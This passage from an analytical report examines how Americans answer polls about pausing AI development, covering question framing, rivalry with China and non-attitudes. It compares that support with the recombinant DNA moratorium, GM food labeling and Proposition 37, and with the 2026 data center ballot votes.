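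The correction shows that acquiescence barely changed the overall result in this survey. It does not show how many people contradicted themselves, because people who agreed with both statements cancel out people who disagreed with both when the answers are averaged.

### Rivalry with China

One objection to a pause is that China might not pause. Fox News raised a version of this objection in December 2025 by asking voters to choose between a careful approach and staying ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that about 8 in 10 of the 1,001 voters chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. TIME reported that in a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI.

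Both questions favor caution, because hardly anyone opposes being careful. Neither is about slowing down, despite Fox's headline. A voter could want American companies to be careful and still want them to beat China.

America's New Majority Project (2024), a Republican-aligned polling group, found a larger shift by asking the same question twice. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that let AI develop "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. At first, 19% chose speed, 66% chose limits and 15% didn't know. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share choosing speed rose to 33%, still a minority. Some of the 14-point rise may come from respondents guessing which answer the pollster expected once it mentioned China.

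Many people who worry about China leading in AI also support oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of the US leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading at 6 or higher. Slightly more, 78%, gave such a rating to the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems. At least half of respondents must therefore have rated both American leadership and oversight at 6 or higher.

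Asking people to rate goals separately can show which they value more, though it doesn't force them to choose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in AP-NORC's September poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

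The argument about China may still reduce support for particular policies. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey, 55% of voters supported developing shared safety standards with other countries after being told that opponents feared adversaries like China would carry on "without restrictions". In the same survey, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release, where the opposing argument was about innovation and government control. The two proposals differ in other ways, so the 16-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the argument about China.

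None of these questions asked whether the US should pause even if China refused to. Support for that could be much lower than for a pause by both countries. Many Americans also doubt that a joint pause would last. America's New Majority Project found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

### Mandate or non-attitude

Advocates treat the majorities as a mandate. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* argues that politicians have an incentive to back a slowdown because a strong majority of voters want one. The Future of Life Institute (2025) concluded from its own poll that Americans want strong safeguards even though they see the development of advanced AI as inevitable.

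Skeptics suspect that many of the answers are non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people with no prior opinion. Even Rethink Priorities, which described support for a pause as robust, warned that the topic was new to most respondents and that polls might be measuring "pseudo-opinions".

There is good evidence that people improvise their answers about human extinction. In YouGov's follow-up poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but later in the same interview 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The second figure should not be higher, because the first question already covered nuclear weapons. Many people evidently became concerned when they heard a specific cause. AI Impacts notes that the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another with a different framing,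 and refers to people's true attitudes "insofar as they exist".

Even a simple question about whether AI will do more good or harm can produce very different results. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm, while a Monmouth University poll from early 2023 found 9%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options, and 46% of its respondents expected equal amounts of good and harm.

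In the AIMS data, Bullock and colleagues found that support for slowing AI rose with perceived risk (a correlation of 0.60) and fell with trust in AI technologies (−0.46). If people were improvising their answers, these correlations should be weak. Acquiescence can't explain the negative correlation, because someone who agrees with everything would say both that they trust chatbots and that AI should slow down, which would push the correlation up. Together with demographics and trust in government and industry, these attitudes accounted for about 46% of the variation in support for slowing AI. This is probably the best evidence that most people are expressing a real attitude, even if it is closer to general wariness than to a view about a particular policy.

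A mandate requires voters to hold a real opinion and to care enough about it to reward or punish politicians. The skeptics have a stronger case on the second requirement. In a June poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list.

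Despite Jain's result, these voters may have opinions about a pause, just as people can firmly support seat-belt laws without ever naming them as a top issue. But it is hard to believe that a quarter of the electorate literally expects AI to kill everyone and ranks other issues higher. Some are probably expressing unease, or see extinction as too distant to affect their vote.

People may also form firmer opinions as they use AI more. In the 2023 follow-up, YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. If other people come to resemble these users, many of the roughly one in five who were undecided in 2023 could come to oppose a pause.

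## Public opinion on recombinant DNA and genetically modified food compared

Recombinant DNA and genetically modified (GM) food both led to pauses and are useful precedents for AI in different ways. Detailed polling on recombinant DNA came about a decade after the pauses, while pollsters followed one GM food proposal from a large early lead to its defeat by voters.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often so that a bacterium will copy the result. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter in *Science* in July 1974, gave some early examples. In one, biologists had joined frog DNA to bacterial DNA, and the combination replicated inside *E. coli*.

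Berg, Baltimore and nine others signed the letter, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique. They asked other scientists to hold off on two types of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and the open questions were at least partly resolved. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested but all of them complied, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

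That condition was fairly easy to meet and much less demanding than the one in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed on terms for resuming the work. Some lawyers also attended, but the public had no say.

In 1976, Harvard University planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It covered only the more dangerous experiments, which required either of the two highest of four containment levels under National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

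The council also asked for a citizens' panel to study the question. Some people wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but the city manager rejected this in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). According to Cambridge Day, none of the seven residents who served had done biology research. They included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead with safeguards.

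The Harvard Crimson reported that the panel wanted laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines and some extra restrictions. The council made the recommendations law in February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. According to the National Library of Medicine, the new rules went beyond NIH's by requiring safety training for laboratory workers and seats for technicians on the committees overseeing the research.

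The panel is a rare example of ordinary citizens studying a proposed pause for months before giving an opinion. They chose regulation over a longer halt, as most voters did when the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between guardrails and a ban. But the panel's seven members were not a representative sample, and Cambridge Day's account suggests that the scientists who favored the research argued their case better.

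### What Americans thought a decade later

Few national polls covered recombinant DNA during the 1974 moratorium, so there is little evidence of whether the public would have supported it. The first detailed survey appeared in *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress on science. The polling firm Louis Harris & Associates interviewed a probability sample of 1,273 adults by telephone in October and November 1986. OTA compared some results with earlier polls, but its oldest figure on genetic engineering dates from 1982.

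By 1986, few Americans wanted to stop research into genetic engineering. When Harris asked whether it should be "continued" or "stopped", 82% said continued, 13% said stopped and 5% were not sure, according to *The Future of Biotechnology*, the last chapter of OTA's report. Harris offered no middle option, so some of the 82% might have chosen a slower pace or a temporary halt. The feared accidents had not happened by then, which probably reassured many people.

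However, 77% of respondents thought strict regulation was necessary, and 33% agreed that it would be better if people did not know how to alter cells genetically. Of that second group, 63% still wanted the research to continue, so about a fifth of all adults held both views. If respondents had been asked only whether it would be better not to have the knowledge, opposition to the research would have looked much larger than it was.

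Support also depended on who would use the technology and on what scale. Of those surveyed, 82% approved of small experimental releases of altered organisms into the environment, but only 42% would let companies use such organisms on a large scale, even if the environmental risk was very small, and 53% would not. OTA thought this was mainly because people expected less control over a large commercial release. Americans who accept AI research in a university may similarly oppose a company releasing a powerful system to millions of users.

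Uncertainty about the risk also seems to have lowered approval. OTA asked about an organism that would greatly increase farm production but might wipe out some local species of plants or fish. Approval was 55% when the risk was 1 in 1,000 but 46% when it was "unknown, but very remote", although most people would presumably consider 1 in 1,000 the higher risk. AI researchers disagree widely about the dangers of superintelligence, so this aversion to unknown risks may partly explain why the public is more cautious about AI.

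OTA concluded that "obstruction of technological development is not a popular cause" in mid-1980s America. Slowing AI development is more popular today than stopping genetic research was then. But the OTA survey came twelve years after scientists warned about the research, while pollsters began asking about AI within weeks of the 2023 letter. A fairer comparison would use a genetic research poll from 1974 or 1975.

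### GM food and the demand for labels

GM food comes from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, including some varieties of corn and soybeans. The European Union had a de facto moratorium on new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, when it stopped approving them without a formal ban. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium in a referendum. This is probably the closest precedent for a public vote on an AI pause, because the referendum was national and proposed a temporary halt. In the US, the main political fight was over whether companies should have to label GM food.

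Americans seemed to want labels on GM food when pollsters asked about them, but few mentioned the subject unprompted. Hallman, Cuite and Morin (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Labeling Genetically Modified Foods*, reported a national online survey by Rutgers University. The researchers first asked what information people would like added to food labels, and only 7% mentioned GM ingredients, according to *Rutgers Study Americans' Perceptions on GM Food Labeling* (2013), a summary by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. When the researchers asked directly whether GM food should be labeled, 73% said yes.

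*Most Americans Pay Little Attention to Genetically Modified Foods, Survey Says* (Rutgers University, 2013) reported that 53% of respondents said they knew very little or nothing about GM food, and 25% had never heard of it. Only 26% realized that the law did not already require labels. Hallman concluded that demand for labels "depends a great deal on how you ask the question".

The gap between 7% and 73% shows that a large majority can favor a measure even when very few people bring the subject up unprompted. This was also the case with AI, which hardly anyone named in 2023 as the country's most important problem. The gap doesn't show that the 73% were insincere, since people can want something that didn't occur to them during a survey.

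A 2015 survey by Oklahoma State University found that 80.44% of respondents supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, according to MedCity News. Nearly all food contains DNA, because it comes from living things, so such a label would give shoppers almost no information. Indiana Public Media's *Americans Support DNA Labeling* noted that the question came at the end of a long list of policies, most of them recognizable, and that respondents could only choose "support" or "oppose". Some respondents probably misread the question as another one about genetic engineering, or supported the policy because labels generally sound harmless.

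In McFadden and Lusk's *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, nearly equal numbers of people wanted mandatory labels on food containing DNA and on GM food. When given the option, most preferred to leave decisions about GM food to experts. After answering factual questions about GM food, people rated their own knowledge somewhat lower and the food slightly safer. McFadden and Lusk questioned whether opinion polls were a good basis for policy on GM food.

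AI pollsters could adapt the DNA question as a check by asking about pausing a harmless kind of software with a technical name, then comparing the result with support for pausing frontier AI. If support for the two pauses was similar, many respondents would probably be reacting to the words "pause" and "AI" rather than to the proposal.

### Proposition 37

In November 2012, California voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM produce and packaged foods. The measure led by 61% to 25% in a September poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times, according to the newspaper's *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*.

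Then the opposition began advertising. UC Davis School of Law (2012) estimated that by October 14, agricultural and food companies had given $35.6 million to defeat the measure, while its supporters had given $7.7 million. The opponents included Monsanto, Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Nestlé USA, according to The Hagstrom Report, an agricultural news service. USC's next poll, of 1,504 registered voters, found the two sides nearly tied.

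Pepperdine University and the California Business Roundtable, an association of large employers, ran a separate series of polls and found an even steeper fall in support for Proposition 37. The Los Angeles Times (*Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds*) and Truthout (*Support for California GMO Labeling Proposal Drops Following Industry-Funded Ad Blitz*) reported the results.

| Poll, 2012 | For | Against | Undecided |
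|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperdine, mid-September | 67% | – | – |
| USC/Los Angeles Times, September 17–23 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Pepperdine, early October | 48.3% | 40.2% | 11.5% |
| USC/Los Angeles Times, October 15–21 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Pepperdine, late October | 39% | 50% | 11% |

The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, who was also studying the vote, could not recall such a dramatic change in such a short time. In *Support for Prop 37 Dips Below 50%*, Lusk (2012) added that positive advertisements were far less effective than negative ones in the research he had worked on.

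Between September and October, support for the measure in the USC polls fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17, while the undecided share stayed at 14%. The net shift was therefore from yes to no, rather than from undecided to no.

The Los Angeles Times' *California’s Prop. 37 food labeling initiative trailing badly* reported that the measure was losing by 42.7% to 57.3% with about a fifth of the votes counted, and put the opposition's funds at more than $44 million. The final result was closer, and PBS's *Poll finds Americans support GMO food labeling* described narrow defeats in California, Washington and Oregon, despite wide public support for labels in polls. Pepperdine's last poll may therefore have exaggerated the fall in support, but the measure had certainly lost its early lead.

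Some of the early support was probably shallow, given how little people knew about GM food. But voters can also hold a real opinion and change it when they hear about a drawback they hadn't considered or see what the measure actually says. "Should food companies label GM products?" is a simpler question than whether to pass a particular law. A pause on AI would likewise have to be turned from a sentence in a survey into a legal text with definitions, exemptions and penalties.

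### How AI compares

Most of the people who called for the 1974 moratorium would themselves have to stop work. They needed their colleagues to cooperate, but they did not need a law or public support. The 2023 AI letter came from a think tank and was addressed mainly to companies that the signatories did not run. Those companies kept training new systems. Supporters of an AI pause therefore depend much more on governments, which is one reason they commission polls. This makes them more like the backers of Proposition 37, who included consumer groups and the organic food industry.

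Public familiarity is harder to compare. In the OTA survey, 24% had heard "almost nothing" about genetic engineering and 44% could not say what it meant. By 2013, GM ingredients were in many American foods, but a quarter of people had never heard of them. AI is more visible because anyone can talk to a chatbot, so views on AI in general are probably firmer than views on GM food were. But using a chatbot teaches people little about superintelligence, which nobody has used, or about the likely effects of a pause.

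Nobody has yet tested how an expensive opposition campaign would affect support for an AI pause. YouGov's 2023 experiment is a weak substitute because respondents read a short counterargument from critics and answered immediately, whereas Californians saw weeks of advertising before voting on labels for genetically modified food.

The lead in AI polls is not obviously safer than the one Proposition 37 lost. In USC's September poll, 71% of people who took a side supported the labeling measure. That is within the range of the April 2023 polls on a six-month AI pause, and close to the Sanders-Casar bill's 73% among those taking a side in September 2026. The bill then led by 68% to 25%. It would still lead by 51% to 42% after the 17-point swing that USC measured, but it would fall behind after a swing as large as the one Pepperdine measured, in which support fell by 28 points.

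California is only one precedent, though, and Swiss voters approved their country's moratorium in a referendum. Perhaps they were more hostile to GM food from the start. Farmers could also easily do without GM crops, since they had other seeds. AI companies would tell voters that a pause meant giving up jobs, medical advances and a lead over China, and they would have far more money at stake than Monsanto did.

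Public opinion has affected policy unevenly in these cases. In the recombinant DNA dispute, scientists set the first rules themselves. Over a few years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Local politicians did more, and Cambridge, Berkeley and San Diego all sought to regulate the research at their universities.

Supporters of GM labels lost ballot measures but later got a national labeling law. Vermont passed its own law in 2014, and in July 2016 Congress passed one requiring companies to disclose "bioengineered" food. Compliance became mandatory in January 2022, according to Oklahoma State University Extension. Polls may have helped the national law pass, but food companies also had a reason to prefer one national rule to different rules in each state. A national pause on AI would not give AI companies a similar advantage, except perhaps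 a company that was falling behind.

### The data center votes of November 2026

Unlike the backers of Proposition 37, opponents of data centers have kept their majorities on election day. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data center construction on ballots in 10 states on November 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). By either count, only one result favored the industry. Earlier in the year, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent citywide ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88%, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

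The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026). But the result was not a clear vote for data centers. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large projects. The measure would not have affected the data center that the city had already cleared the way for, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, said the vote was not simply a referendum on data centers. Supporters said that a campaign against the measure had played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), which is at least a small similarity to Proposition 37.

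These votes are better evidence than polls in one way, because people had to turn out and their choices had consequences. But they are weak evidence about a national pause on frontier AI, because the motives were largely local. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution.

The consequences of voting yes are also different. A town that turns away a data center may lose tax revenue and construction jobs, but its residents can use the same chatbots the next day. A national pause could deny everyone better systems, and voters would have to consider whether China would pause too. The places that voted were also not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents have already organized against a project or fear that one is coming. Canary Media's *Data centers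 are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) describes city restrictions as a sign of growing opposition but notes that they carry much less weight than a state ban or a national moratorium.

The OTA survey shows how much location can matter. In 1986, 13% of Americans opposed small field tests of altered organisms in general, but 32% opposed a test in their own community, even with no direct risk to humans. (The report's summary says 63% favored a local test, but the chapter's figure of 53% must be right, since 63% would take the total well over 100%.) The two questions differed in other ways, but location probably explains much of the gap.

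Votes on local data centers could likewise make the public look more hostile to AI development than it is. They could also miss some opposition, because a person who wants Congress to halt frontier AI may still vote for a data center that would pay for the local school.
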